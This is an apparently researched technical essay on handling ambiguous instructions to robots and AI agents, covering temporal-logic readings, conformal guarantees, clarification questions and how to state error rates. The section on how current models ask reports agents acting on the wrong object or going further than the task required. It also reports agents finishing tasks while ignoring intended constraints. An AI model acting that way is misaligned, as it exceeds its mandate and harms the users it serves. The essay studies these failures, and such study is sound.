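For the A/B/C instruction, the planner needs only the global formula, F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A. On any route that satisfies it, the robot stays out of A for the full ten seconds and is in B or C at some point in that time.

- If it is in B, then F[0,10] B holds, which is the left half of the local formula.
- If it is in C, then F[0,10] C holds. Since G[0,10] ¬A holds too, so does the right half, F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A.

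The local formula is true when either of its halves is true, so it holds in both cases. The global formula therefore implies the local one. The converse fails because a trip to B through A satisfies the local formula but not the global one. The same argument covers the two versions in which the robot may enter A after it arrives, since a robot that never enters A has not entered it on the way. A plan that meets the global formula satisfies all four defensible readings of the sentence.

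The choice of formula affects calibration. In the two-team example, if the planner follows the translator's local formulas, up to 17 routes could fail some reading at a threshold of 0.30, so the builder would have to lower the threshold to 0.20. If the software replaces each local formula with the global one before planning, at most 9 accepted cases go wrong, and the threshold can stay at 0.30.

Other instructions have no single strictest reading. In one of Fushimi and colleagues' test sentences, the robot must go to B within 10 seconds and then to C within 15 or D within 5, while avoiding A. In three of the sentence's five readings, the robot must visit B whether it then goes to C or D. In the other two, it can either go to B and then C, or go to D within 5 seconds of the start. None of the five formulas implies all the others, but the robot can satisfy them all by reaching B and then C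 in time and staying out of A for the first 25 seconds. To find this plan, the planner has to work on the *conjunction*, which joins all five formulas with "and". A robot that reached B and then D at second 12 would fail the two readings that treat D as a separate alternative.

### When no output fits every reading

"Sort the records by date" can mean ascending or descending order. Unless all the records have the same date, no list satisfies both readings, so every list counts as an error and the system can avoid an error only by abstaining. Returning both lists might help a person, but not a program that takes the first row to be the latest record.

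Two readings can also be logically compatible even though the robot has no route that satisfies both. In the earlier example, the robot could drive 12 metres through A or 20 metres around it. At 2 metres per second, it covers the longer route in exactly 10 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the longer route takes more than 13 seconds, so the robot can satisfy the local reading, by driving through A in 8 seconds, but not the global one.

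### Planning with a probability for each formula

A planner needs a rule for choosing a behaviour when none satisfies every reading. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) give the planner a list of candidate formulas, each with a probability, and propose four criteria for judging a behaviour. Under each criterion, a formula scores 1 if the behaviour satisfies it and −1 if it doesn't.

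- *Most likely* uses only the score of the most probable formula.
- *Maximum coverage* adds up the scores of all the formulas and ignores their probabilities.
- *Minimum regret* multiplies each score by the formula's probability before adding.
- *Chance constrained* does the same, but only for the most probable formulas. It keeps adding formulas to the list until their probabilities reach 1 minus a chosen risk level, and drops the rest.

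The next table applies them to the three trips, with plausibilities of 0.7 for the local reading and 0.3 for the global one, rounded from Fushimi and colleagues' parser weights.

| Criterion | To B through A | To C, staying out of A | To C through A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Maximum coverage | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Minimum regret | 0.4 | 1 | −1 |
| Chance constrained, 10% risk level | 0.4 | 1 | −1 |
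| Chance constrained, 30% risk level | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Under the most-likely criterion, the trip to B through A ties with the trip that avoids A, so a planner that prefers short routes may well drive through A. At a risk level of 30 percent, the chance-constrained criterion makes the choice depend on rounding, which should not decide a matter of safety. With the weight rounded, the local formula alone reaches the required 0.7, so the planner may again drive through A. The parser's own weight for that formula is just under 0.68, so both formulas would stay on the list and the planner would avoid A.

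The name "minimum regret" is misleading, because decision theorists usually use it to mean minimising the largest shortfall from the best achievable result, whereas Shah and colleagues' criterion measures average satisfaction. A behaviour that satisfies formulas with total probability p scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The trip to B through A satisfies formulas with total probability 0.7, so it scores 0.4. Maximising this score is the same as minimising the average-reading risk, applied to behaviour.

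When some plan satisfies every formula, both minimum regret and maximum coverage will pick such a plan, because only such a plan gets the top score. When none exists, they can pick different plans. Shah and colleagues give an example with three formulas, which have probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. The robot can satisfy the first two together, but only by staying out of a place that the third requires it to visit, so no plan meets the every-reading standard. Maximum coverage picks a plan that satisfies the two unlikely formulas and violates the likely one, for a score of 2 − 1 = 1. Minimum regret picks a plan that satisfies the likely one, for a score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

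### Setting a table

Shah and colleagues tested the criteria on a robot arm that sets a dinner table with eight pieces. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl form a stack, so the robot has to place them in that order, which leaves 6,720 valid orderings. An earlier system had inferred 25 candidate formulas from 30 human demonstrations. The true formula was among them, but ranked fourth in probability.

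The researchers trained one policy for each criterion by reinforcement learning, then ran it 20 times on the arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Violations on the arm (of 20) | Violations in simulation (of 20,000) | Different orderings in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, 10% | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
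| Chance constrained, 30% | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering rules, and the robot that followed only that formula broke the missing rule about half the time. The policy with a 30 percent risk level used only the three most likely formulas, which did not include the true one, yet it surprisingly violated the true formula in just 13 of 20,000 runs. Presumably those three formulas already imposed the necessary order, much as the global formula covers the local reading.

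Caution had drawbacks here too. The minimum-regret policy used fewer than half as many orderings as the chance-constrained ones, and its planning problem had 3,025 states to track for the formulas alone, compared with 193 for the most likely formula. But setting a table is an easy test, because placing the plate first takes no longer than placing it last.

### From a set of readings to the intended one

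A system can combine a statistical guarantee for its translator with one for its planner. Suppose the translator returns a set of candidate formulas that contains the user's intended reading with probability at least 1 − ε. Conformal prediction can provide this guarantee if the calibration labels record what users meant. Suppose also that the robot's behaviour satisfies every formula in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. The behaviour might violate a formula because a wheel slips, or because the robot learned its policy by trial and error and nobody proved the policy correct.

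The robot can fail the user only if the intended formula is missing from the set or the behaviour violates some formula in the set. The chance that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

P(intention met) ≥ 1 − ε − δ

With an ε of 5 percent and a δ of 1 percent, the robot does what the user meant at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not the two kinds of failure are independent.

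Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves a more general result for the case where δ is 0. The system picks the action whose worst outcome over the set is best. The truth lies in the set with probability at least 1 − ε, and whenever it does, the actual outcome is at least as good as that worst case. If obeying the user is worth 1 and disobeying 0, and some plan satisfies the whole set, the worst case is 1 and the result gives the bound above. For the sorting request, every list has a worst case of 0, so the theorem guarantees only that the outcome will be worth at least 0, which is true of anything the system might do.

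Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) show in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that this worst-case rule is the best one for a cautious decision maker who knows only how often the sets contain the truth. Someone who also knows how likely each reading is can sometimes do better.

If the system abstains when it finds no common plan, the robot acts against the user's intention on at most ε + δ of all instructions. This is a bound on joint risk, so the share of executed plans that go against the user's intention can be higher.

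The sum is often pessimistic. A set that contains the global formula but omits the local one counts as a miss for every user who meant the local reading, even though the resulting plan would satisfy that reading too. A builder who has recorded what users meant could avoid this by calibrating on the behaviour directly, counting an error only when the robot's route violates the reading the user meant. With the two-part bound, however, the builder can replace the planner and measure a new δ without asking any more users what they meant.

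### Supervaluationism

Philosophers who hold *supervaluationism* apply a similar standard to sentences. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) considers every sharpening of a sentence's vague words, meaning every way of making them precise that respects their ordinary meaning. He counts the sentence as true if it is true on all of these sharpenings, false if it is false on all of them, and neither otherwise. He treats ambiguity the same way, with the separate meanings in place of the sharpenings.

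By this standard, "The robot obeyed the instruction" is true after the trip to C that avoids A, false after the trip to C through A, and neither true nor false after the trip to B through A.

Fine's main argument concerns linked sentences. Suppose a blob is on the border between pink and red, and also on the border of small. "The blob is pink", "The blob is red" and "The blob is small" are then all unsettled. "The blob is pink and small" is unsettled too, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the line between the colours makes it both. Checking each sharpening separates these last two sentences, but a theory that works out a sentence's value from the values of its parts can't, because their parts have the same values.

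Supervaluationism suits vague instructions well. "Stay near the wall" has infinitely many possible formulas, each with a different distance limit, but a robot that keeps within half a metre of the wall satisfies every reasonable one, so the builder only has to find a clear case of "near".

The main objection to supervaluationism is that it accepts general claims that no particular case makes true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates this with childhood. On every sharpening of "child", some day is the last day of childhood, so supervaluationists must accept that there is such a day. But for each particular day, they deny that it is the last, which leaves critics wondering what the general claim could mean. Fine replies that the day changes from one sharpening to the next, so the claim can be true on all of them without making "child" precise.

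Even if that reply is right, it doesn't help a system that has to sort records. "One of the two orders is correct" is true on both the ascending and the descending reading, but each order is correct on only one reading, and the system has to return a particular order. A builder who applies the every-reading standard must therefore find a single behaviour that passes on all readings, rather than a separate behaviour for each.

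Another objection, from the philosopher Michael Tye, is that a sentence that would be true on each of its meanings is not therefore true, because nobody has chosen a meaning yet. This seems to matter less for robots, because a user will be content with behaviour that satisfies every reading, whichever one she meant.

The any-reading criterion has a counterpart in philosophy called *subvaluationism*, which counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one sharpening. On this view, "The robot obeyed" and "The robot disobeyed" are both true after the trip to B through A. In *Logic for Equivocators*, David Lewis studies how to reason with ambiguous sentences that are true on some meaning, and points out that ordinary arguments can fail when their premises rely on different meanings. For example, an auditor might accept "The robot obeyed", which is true on the local reading, and "If it obeyed,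 it stayed out of A", which is true on the global one. She would then wrongly conclude that the robot stayed out of A.

### What caution costs

If 70 percent of users mean the local reading, a robot that always takes the 20-metre route instead of the 12-metre one drives 8 unnecessary metres for those users, or an average of 5.6 metres per instruction. Whether the extra distance is justified depends on what is in A.

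Refusing to act can be worse than taking a detour. Kiyani and colleagues note that a system could guarantee safety by never acting, but would then be useless. Requiring behaviour to satisfy every reading pushes a system toward inaction whenever the readings conflict.

A 94 percent bound is an average over everything the robot does, so the failures it allows could be concentrated in the few cases where the candidate set contained only the local formula and the robot drove through A. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) studies stricter guarantees that hold for each type of action separately. These would expose this kind of problem, but they can require larger sets or make the system fall back on a safe default more often.

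A rare reading can also make the system refuse people who meant the common one. Suppose 99 out of 100 employees who ask for records "by date" want the newest first, and one wants the oldest first. If both readings are on the list, the system refuses all 100. The obvious remedy is to drop readings below some level of plausibility and add their probability to ε. If a fifth of all requests are like this one, dropping the rare reading adds 0.2 percentage points to the bound.

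That calculation is reliable only if the weights are accurate. The parser's weight of 0.01 for avoiding A throughout in "reach B and then C while avoiding A" is probably much too low, so dropping that reading could add far more than 1 percent to the error rate on such instructions, and some of the errors would be dangerous. A better policy would consider what the system gives up by satisfying each reading. If satisfying an unlikely reading only lengthens the route, the robot can usually accept the detour. If the reading rules out every useful output, as in the sorting example, the builder has reason to check more closely how plausible it is.

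Sometimes the user never decided between the readings. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, argues that when the facts leave a question open, a rational agent has to settle it arbitrarily, and that the choice then constrains later ones. A sorting program could do the same by choosing newest first and keeping to it. This would be a poor approach if the user had an order in mind and the program didn't know which.

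Satisfying every reading can also mean doing more than anyone asked. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, three candidate formulas each send the robot to a different place, and the robot satisfies all of them by visiting all three. The person who gave the task wanted only one visit, but the formulas don't forbid the other two, so no score penalizes them, even though they take time and may disturb someone. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) acknowledge that trying to satisfy many candidate formulas can constrain a task too much, and they have the robot ask its teacher to judge doubtful executions instead.

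## Asking the user which reading was meant

A robot can avoid both the guess and the detour by asking. Suppose it tells the supervisor that its shortest route to B crosses A and asks whether that is acceptable. If she says no, the local formula, which was as valid as the global one before her answer, is now wrong because it allows a trip she has ruled out.

Once the system has asked the user a question, correctness depends on the reading the user chose, so the label applies to the whole exchange of sentence, question and answer. A guarantee for such a system requires calibration cases in which people answered the same questions the system will ask, because different wording can lead to different answers. One answer may also leave several readings open. For example, the supervisor's "no" doesn't settle whether the robot may enter A after it arrives.

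### Choosing among actions

In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023), a language model writes four possible next steps for a robot, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction sets the minimum probability for keeping an option. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks the right one, or stops the robot if none is right.

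The theorem guarantees correct plans for at least 1 − ε of tasks, where ε is the chosen error rate. If people always answer accurately, the robot can fail only when the right option is missing from the set. For tasks with several steps, the method calibrates on the correct step with the lowest confidence, as ConformalNL2LTL later did for formulas.

The study compared its method on real robots with one that never asks and another that selects the most probable options until their probabilities add up to a fixed total. In the first task, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target of 75 percent. In the second, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 percent.

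| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting | conformal | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting | fixed total | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting | never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | conformal | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | fixed total | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because the guarantee covers the plan and not the robot's grip. When the weaker GPT-3.5 replaced PaLM 2-L, the main model, kitchen plans were still 87 percent correct, but the share of trials in which the user was asked a question rose from 67 to 86 percent.

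When several options are acceptable, such as Coke or Sprite for someone who wants a soda, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option with the highest probability, as in expanded admission. This suits a person with no preference, but it would be a mistake for the A/B/C instruction, because the set might contain only the local formula and the robot would then drive through A without asking.

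### Editing a translation

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) lets the user correct part of a formula. It translates a sentence into Linear Temporal Logic and shows which phrase produced which fragment of the formula. The user can add, change or delete a fragment, and the software then translates the sentence again.

Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be hard for a neural translator, and gave the formula they meant for each. At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous, and only the writer's intended meaning counted as correct. The model Codex translated 16 correctly at the first attempt and a total of 31 after at most three rounds of editing. But the researchers report making these edits themselves, and they had the experts' formulas, so the result shows what the interface allows more than what an ordinary user would achieve.

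Codex translated one sentence, "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps," as requiring b exactly two steps after a, but the expert meant b at the same step or the next one. To fix this, a user has to notice the mistake and write b ∨ X b, where X means "at the next step".

Their main example of ambiguous grouping is "a holds until b holds or always a holds". It could mean (a U b) ∨ G a, which is what the expert wanted, or a U (b ∨ G a). The two formulas are equivalent, because if a holds until a moment from which it always holds, then it holds throughout. A question about the grouping would waste the user's time, and a solver could prevent the question by checking equivalence first.

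### Comparing behaviours

*Formal Dialogue Model for Language Grounding Error Recovery*, a Brown University project by Danas, Nelson and colleagues, has the robot ask about routes because most people can judge a route more easily than a formula. It extends *semantic differencing*, which searches for behaviours that satisfy one specification and violate another. For each of the ten most likely formulas for a command, the extended method looks for a route that satisfies that formula and violates as many of the others as possible. The user then says which route fits the command.

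Two routes are enough to distinguish all four defensible formulas for the A/B/C instruction. In the table, "full" means the avoidance lasts the whole ten seconds, and "arrival" means it ends when the robot arrives.

| Route shown to the user | Local, full | Global, full | Local, arrival | Global, arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To B through A | allowed | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
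| To C around A, then into A before second 10 | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

Each formula has a different pair of verdicts, so the supervisor can identify hers with two yes-or-no answers and never see a logical symbol.

Danas and colleagues tested the parts of their system separately. The translator ranked the correct formula first for 78 to 80 percent of commands and in its top ten for 98 to 99 percent. Finding the routes took one or two seconds on a simplified map and 3 to 20 seconds on a detailed eight-by-eight grid. The researchers also had 100 crowdworkers each make 38 judgments about whether a route satisfied a command. They excluded about a third of the workers, who scored below 68 percent and were probably not trying. The others were right 75 to 100 percent of the time.

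From these figures they estimated that asking questions would raise accuracy from about 80 percent to between 94 and 99 percent. The 94 percent figure fits a calculation in which answers that are 75 percent accurate repair the translator's mistakes but never spoil a correct formula. But the robot can't tell which formulas are already correct. If it asked about every command and each wrong answer led to a wrong formula, answers with the same 75 percent accuracy would leave only about 74 percent of commands correctly translated, which is worse than not asking.

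### Questions in the form of tests

The same idea works for software. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that AI now writes plausible code faster than people can review it, so researchers should concentrate on turning what users want into machine-checkable specifications. The main obstacle, in his view, is that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". He thinks a few tests are enough for many purposes if they target the points where a request is most likely to be misunderstood, so he doesn't expect users to write or approve a complete specification.

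His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], without any number that appeared twice. One test on this list separates the two readings.

TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It shows the user one such input and asks whether a proposed output is correct. The user answers yes, no or undefined, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40 to 84 percent and reduced mental effort. The study was small, and because it used benchmark problems, the developers were probably checking code against an intention that the problem supplied rather than their own.

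Lahiri acknowledges that sampling enough candidate programs takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code. Like repeated sampling, the method misses an ambiguity when every candidate follows the same reading, so the user never gets a question about it.

### How often current models ask

Language models often recognise ambiguity without acting on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. When given only the questions, they asked for clarification at most about 5 percent of the time, and even less when relevant Wikipedia passages were added.

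Newer models vary more in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models underspecified office tasks and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43 percent of the way through its actions and Claude halfway through, by which point a robot that needs to ask about A may already be there.

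How often a model asks also depends on the software around it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four agent programs on 48 tasks. It made each task's goal, context or constraints ambiguous, or left them out. The models asked the user in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of these runs in three of the programs, and in 26.6 percent in the fourth.

Their results on constraints are the most relevant to "while avoiding A". When the constraints were ambiguous, agents finished 72.3 percent of tasks, close to the 77.0 percent with full information, but only 33.7 percent of runs both finished and obeyed the intended constraints. A robot that misunderstands what to avoid can carry on, while one that can't tell where to go tends to stop. The researchers estimated that if every run in which the agent asked had then gone as well as a fully specified one, success would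 rise from 12.5 to 36.6 percent with missing goals, but only from 33.7 to 36.8 percent with ambiguous constraints, because agents rarely ask about constraints.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of code. Many of the instructions were deliberately vague about which object the user meant. When an agent acted, it affected the wrong object or went further than the task required in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs, depending on the agent.

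Stating an assumption does not replace asking the user. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and found that three AI research agents mostly failed to notice the gaps. When the agents did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of four conditions, these answers lost more quality than those given when the agents noticed nothing, possibly because agents notice the more serious gaps. Interpretation–answer pairs avoid part of this problem by letting the user choose among several readings.

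A system also has to ask about the right instructions. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) built *AmbiK*, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of nearly identical kitchen tasks, with one ambiguous task in each pair. They tested the method of Ren and colleagues and two other conformal methods on 800 examples from it. The robot typically asked about everything or about nothing. A conformal guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it controls how often the right option is in the set, not which instructions lead to questions. The language models tested were old, and the newest were GPT-4 and Llama 3.

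Ivanova and colleagues add that a robot need not ask about every ambiguous instruction. It should ask which mug someone prefers, but not whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people following instructions seldom asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on an assumption, even though the ambiguity sometimes caused trouble later.

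Training can make questions more useful. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about details that affect a programming task and that users can supply. In tests with simulated users, the model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

### What wrong answers cost

Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work, but the basic bound is short. Let ε be the probability that the intended reading is missing from the candidates, and q the share of instructions that lead to a question. Let η be the probability that a user who is shown the intended reading chooses another one. The system can settle on the wrong reading only if the right one is missing or the user rejects it, so

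P(wrong reading) ≤ ε + qη ≤ ε + η

Wrong answers therefore raise the failure bound by at most η, whether or not they are independent of the translator's errors. If ε is 5 percent, η is 10 percent and users get questions on 20 percent of instructions, the bound is 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 percent. If an instruction needs two answers and users get each wrong 5 percent of the time, η for the whole exchange can be as high as 10 percent.

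A stricter coverage target can raise the overall bound. Suppose lowering ε from 5 to 1 percent enlarges the sets enough to raise the share of instructions that prompt a question from 20 to 80 percent. If η stays at 10 percent, the bound rises from 7 to 9 percent.

The bound also helps decide when a question is worth asking. If an instruction splits 60/40 between two readings, guessing the more plausible one fails 40 percent of the time, so asking reduces errors as long as η is below 40 percent. If the split is 99/1, asking with an η of 5 percent leads to more errors than guessing, which fails only 1 percent of the time.

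The calculation changes when the robot has a safe plan, which here is to always avoid A. With the earlier losses of 10 for an unwanted trip through A and 1 for an unnecessary detour, this plan has an expected loss of 0.6. If the robot asks and 5 percent of users in each group answer wrongly, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.2 from unwanted trips through A, plus 0.6 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.03 from unnecessary detours. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.37, so it is worthwhile only if interrupting the supervisor is less than about a third as bad as an unnecessary detour.

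### Why users answer wrongly

Even people who work with temporal logic misread it, so asking users about formulas will produce some wrong answers. Asking about routes or tests reduces the problem, but some of the crowdworkers in the Brown study who were apparently trying still misjudged a quarter of the routes. A builder has to measure η with the actual users and questions, for instance by asking the users afterwards whether the robot did what they wanted.

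Some users had no settled intention. A supervisor who never thought about the trip to B makes a decision when she answers, so she has no earlier intention to misreport. The guarantee can still hold for the reading she chooses, but η has no clear meaning in her case. This may be common in open-ended work. Wen and colleagues studied 203 cases in which researchers reworded a question after seeing an AI agent's answer, and in 176 of them the final version contained new information. Some of those researchers may have already known what they wanted and left it out, while others may have found out by reading the answer.

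The robot's wording can also sway people. "May I take the short route to B?" and "May I drive through A?" can describe the same trip, but the first leaves out the reason to refuse. A builder can test for this, without knowing what any particular user meant, by giving two wordings to randomly chosen groups of users. Suppose 60 percent choose the local reading with one wording and 45 percent with the other. If the groups had the same intentions, the two error rates must add up to at least 15 percentage points, so at least one wording has an η of 7.5 percent or more. Small groups can also differ by chance.

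Frequent questions may tire users. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 93 percent of permission requests, which the company links to approval fatigue. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But if people start to click "yes" without reading, η rises with q, and a builder who measured η in a short trial will underestimate it.

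### When to stop instead of asking

Asking the user a question can add as much as η to the joint risk, while abstaining adds nothing. The advantage of asking is that the user gets a working robot, so asking makes sense only when a good answer is available.

Asking the user often doesn't settle which reading was meant. The person who gave the instruction may have left, and a passer-by who answers for her is only giving another listener's interpretation. The deadline may be too short, for example if the task must be done in ten seconds and finding the routes takes 20. Or the user may reject every option, which suggests that the intended reading is missing and that she should rephrase the instruction.

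The remaining risk budget can also limit how many questions the system asks. Suppose the budget is 5 percent, the intended reading is missing from the candidates for 4 percent of instructions, and η is 10 percent. The remaining 1 percent allows questions on at most 10 percent of instructions. If 25 percent are unclear, the system should ask about those where an answer would be most useful. It should abstain on the rest unless it can find a route that satisfies every reading.

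## How to state a guarantee when no reading is uniquely correct

A system that can guess, ask, take a detour or abstain can meet the claim "95 percent of translations are correct" in many ways. A buyer who doesn't know how the system met it can't tell how often the robot will do what its users meant. A small hypothetical test set shows how much that rate can vary.

### One test set, several error rates

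A translator returned a formula for each of 100 instructions. Annotators found one valid reading for 80 of them, and the translator got 76 of these right. The other 20, like the A/B/C instruction, have two valid readings, with plausibilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The translator returned the first reading's formula for 12 of these, the second's for 5, and a formula that fits neither for 3.

The advertised 95 percent is 76 out of 80 undisputed instructions. Leaving out the disputed ones is acceptable if they get a figure of their own. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) splits a benchmark this way, comparing models with the majority label where annotators agree and with the full spread of human answers where they don't.

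Over all 100 instructions, every criterion counts the 4 errors on clear instructions and then adds a different amount for the other 20:

- The any-reading risk adds the 3 formulas that fit neither reading, for a total of 7 percent.
- Scoring against the majority label also adds the 5 that follow the second reading, for 12 percent.
- The average-reading risk adds 12 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6 + 3 = 10.8, for 14.8 percent.
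- The every-reading risk, judged on formulas, adds all 20, for 24 percent.

These are error rates on one sample. To turn them into guarantees, the builder applies the threshold rule, (total loss + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, with n = 100. The table gives the smallest risk budget α under which the system may accept all 100 formulas. The last column shows how many it could accept with a 10 percent budget if its score ranked the worst formulas as the most suspect.

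| A formula is wrong if it | Error rate | Smallest budget that accepts all | Accepted with a 10% budget, at best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fits no valid reading | 7% | 7.9% | 100 |
| differs from the majority label | 12% | 12.9% | 97 |
| differs from a reading drawn by plausibility | 14.8% | 15.6% | 94 |
| fails at least one valid reading | 24% | 24.8% | 85 |

The builder has to set the budget before looking at the errors. If the builder sees 7 errors and then chooses an 8 percent budget, the theorem doesn't apply, because the choice of guarantee depended on the data.

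Most of the 24 percent comes from ambiguity in the instructions. Even a flawless translator would score 20 percent, because no formula is correct for two rival readings. Cabannes, Rudi and Bach (2020) note the same effect in training in *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss*. If a model must match every label in a set, it can learn only from examples with a single label.

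The every-reading standard makes more sense for behaviour. Suppose the robot has a plan that satisfies both readings for 14 of the 20 ambiguous instructions, and the software plans for both formulas at once. If the robot acts on all 100 instructions, it violates at least one reading in the other 6 ambiguous cases and in the 4 it misread, so the risk is 10 percent. If it abstains on those 6, the risk falls to 4 percent and it still acts on 94 instructions. The 10 percent is for a different system from the one in the table, because this one needs both formulas for each ambiguous instruction. It is also correct only if the robot carries out its plans perfectly. The finite-sample correction can't be calculated until someone has run the planner and counted the routes that fail.

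### Why the risks come in a fixed order

The any-reading risk is at most the average-reading risk, which is at most the every-reading risk. To prove this, take one accepted output and an instruction with m valid readings. Let ℓⱼ be 1 if the output is wrong on reading j and 0 if it is right, and let λⱼ be the plausibility of reading j. The plausibilities sum to 1.

The any-reading loss is the smallest of the ℓⱼ, because it is 0 as soon as one reading fits. The every-reading loss is the largest. The average-reading loss is λ₁ℓ₁ + … + λₘℓₘ, and a weighted average always lies between the smallest and the largest of the numbers it averages:

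min ℓⱼ ≤ λ₁ℓ₁ + … + λₘℓₘ ≤ max ℓⱼ

All three losses are 0 for an abstention. The inequalities hold for each instruction, so they also hold for the average over all instructions. Cabannes and colleagues study the same three losses under the names infimum, average and supremum, with equal weights in the average.

The proof works for any weights, as long as the outputs and the list of readings stay the same throughout, which helps a builder who doesn't trust the weights. If a share w of users means the first reading of each ambiguous instruction, the average-reading risk in the test set is 19 − 7w percent. A builder who knows only that w is at least one half can report a range of 12 to 15.5 percent. If the split can differ between instructions in unknown ways, the builder can report only the outer limits of 7 and 24 percent. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) uses similar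 extremes in training. It turns a label such as "at least 70 percent cat" into a set of possible distributions, then trains one part of the model on the most favourable distribution and another on the least favourable.

The majority-label risk has no fixed place in this order. The next table leaves the 80 clear instructions unchanged and varies only what the translator does with the other 20.

| Formulas returned for the 20 | Any | Majority label | Average | Every |
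| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all follow the first reading | 4% | 4% | 12% | 24% |
| 12 first, 5 second, 3 neither | 7% | 12% | 14.8% | 24% |
| all follow the second reading | 4% | 24% | 16% | 24% |

The majority-label risk equals the any-reading risk in the first row and the every-reading risk in the last. It can fall outside the range between them if the majority label isn't a valid reading. If most annotators misread 10 of the clear instructions that the translator got right, the majority-label risk in the last row rises to 34 percent, although the every-reading risk is still 24 percent. If the majority instead made the same 4 mistakes as the translator, the majority-label risk in the first row would be zero.

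### What a complete statement names

A buyer needs seven pieces of information to interpret a percentage.

1. *The population of instructions.* The statement should specify who gives the instructions, and where and when. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that average coverage does not imply coverage of subgroups and may not survive a change in the data.

2. *Whose readings count, and by what standard.* This can be the speaker's intention, what competent hearers would accept, or a published convention. Xu and colleagues found that groups of benchmark authors follow different conventions without stating them. A question in the BIRD benchmark asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a particular bank. The reference answer is 2,260, which counts every matching row. Counting each account once gives 55. Three older question sets never count rows in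 this way when the wording leaves the choice open, so a model could be right by one group's convention and wrong by another's.

3. *How the readings were collected.* The statement should give the number of annotators, whether they could accept several readings, and how their answers were combined. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) compares the emotion a speaker meant to express with what listeners heard. The listeners' most common answer matched the intended emotion for 79.1 percent of clips, but only 66.4 percent of individual judgements did.

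4. *Whether success means any reading, an average or every reading.* In the test set, this choice alone moves the risk from 7 to 24 percent. An average also needs a source for its weights. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) expands 1,141 ambiguous questions into 2,689 cases, one for each interpretation a user might have, so a rare interpretation counts as much as a common one. Equal weights would raise the average-reading risk in the test set from 14.8 to 15.5 percent.

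5. *Whether formulas or behaviour are judged.* *ARCS* (2026), a study of database queries, accepts answers with extra columns. If "revenue" could be gross or net, a table that shows both is correct for either user. A test that required the queries themselves to be equivalent would reject it.

6. *How abstentions and questions are counted.* If the translator abstained on all 20 ambiguous instructions, its joint risk would be 4 percent by every criterion, and 95 percent of its accepted formulas would be correct. If it asked about those 20 instead, and users answered a tenth of the questions wrongly, the risk would be 6 percent at a price of 20 questions. *ARCS* reports that price separately as user effort, which depends on how much text a simulated user reads and writes.

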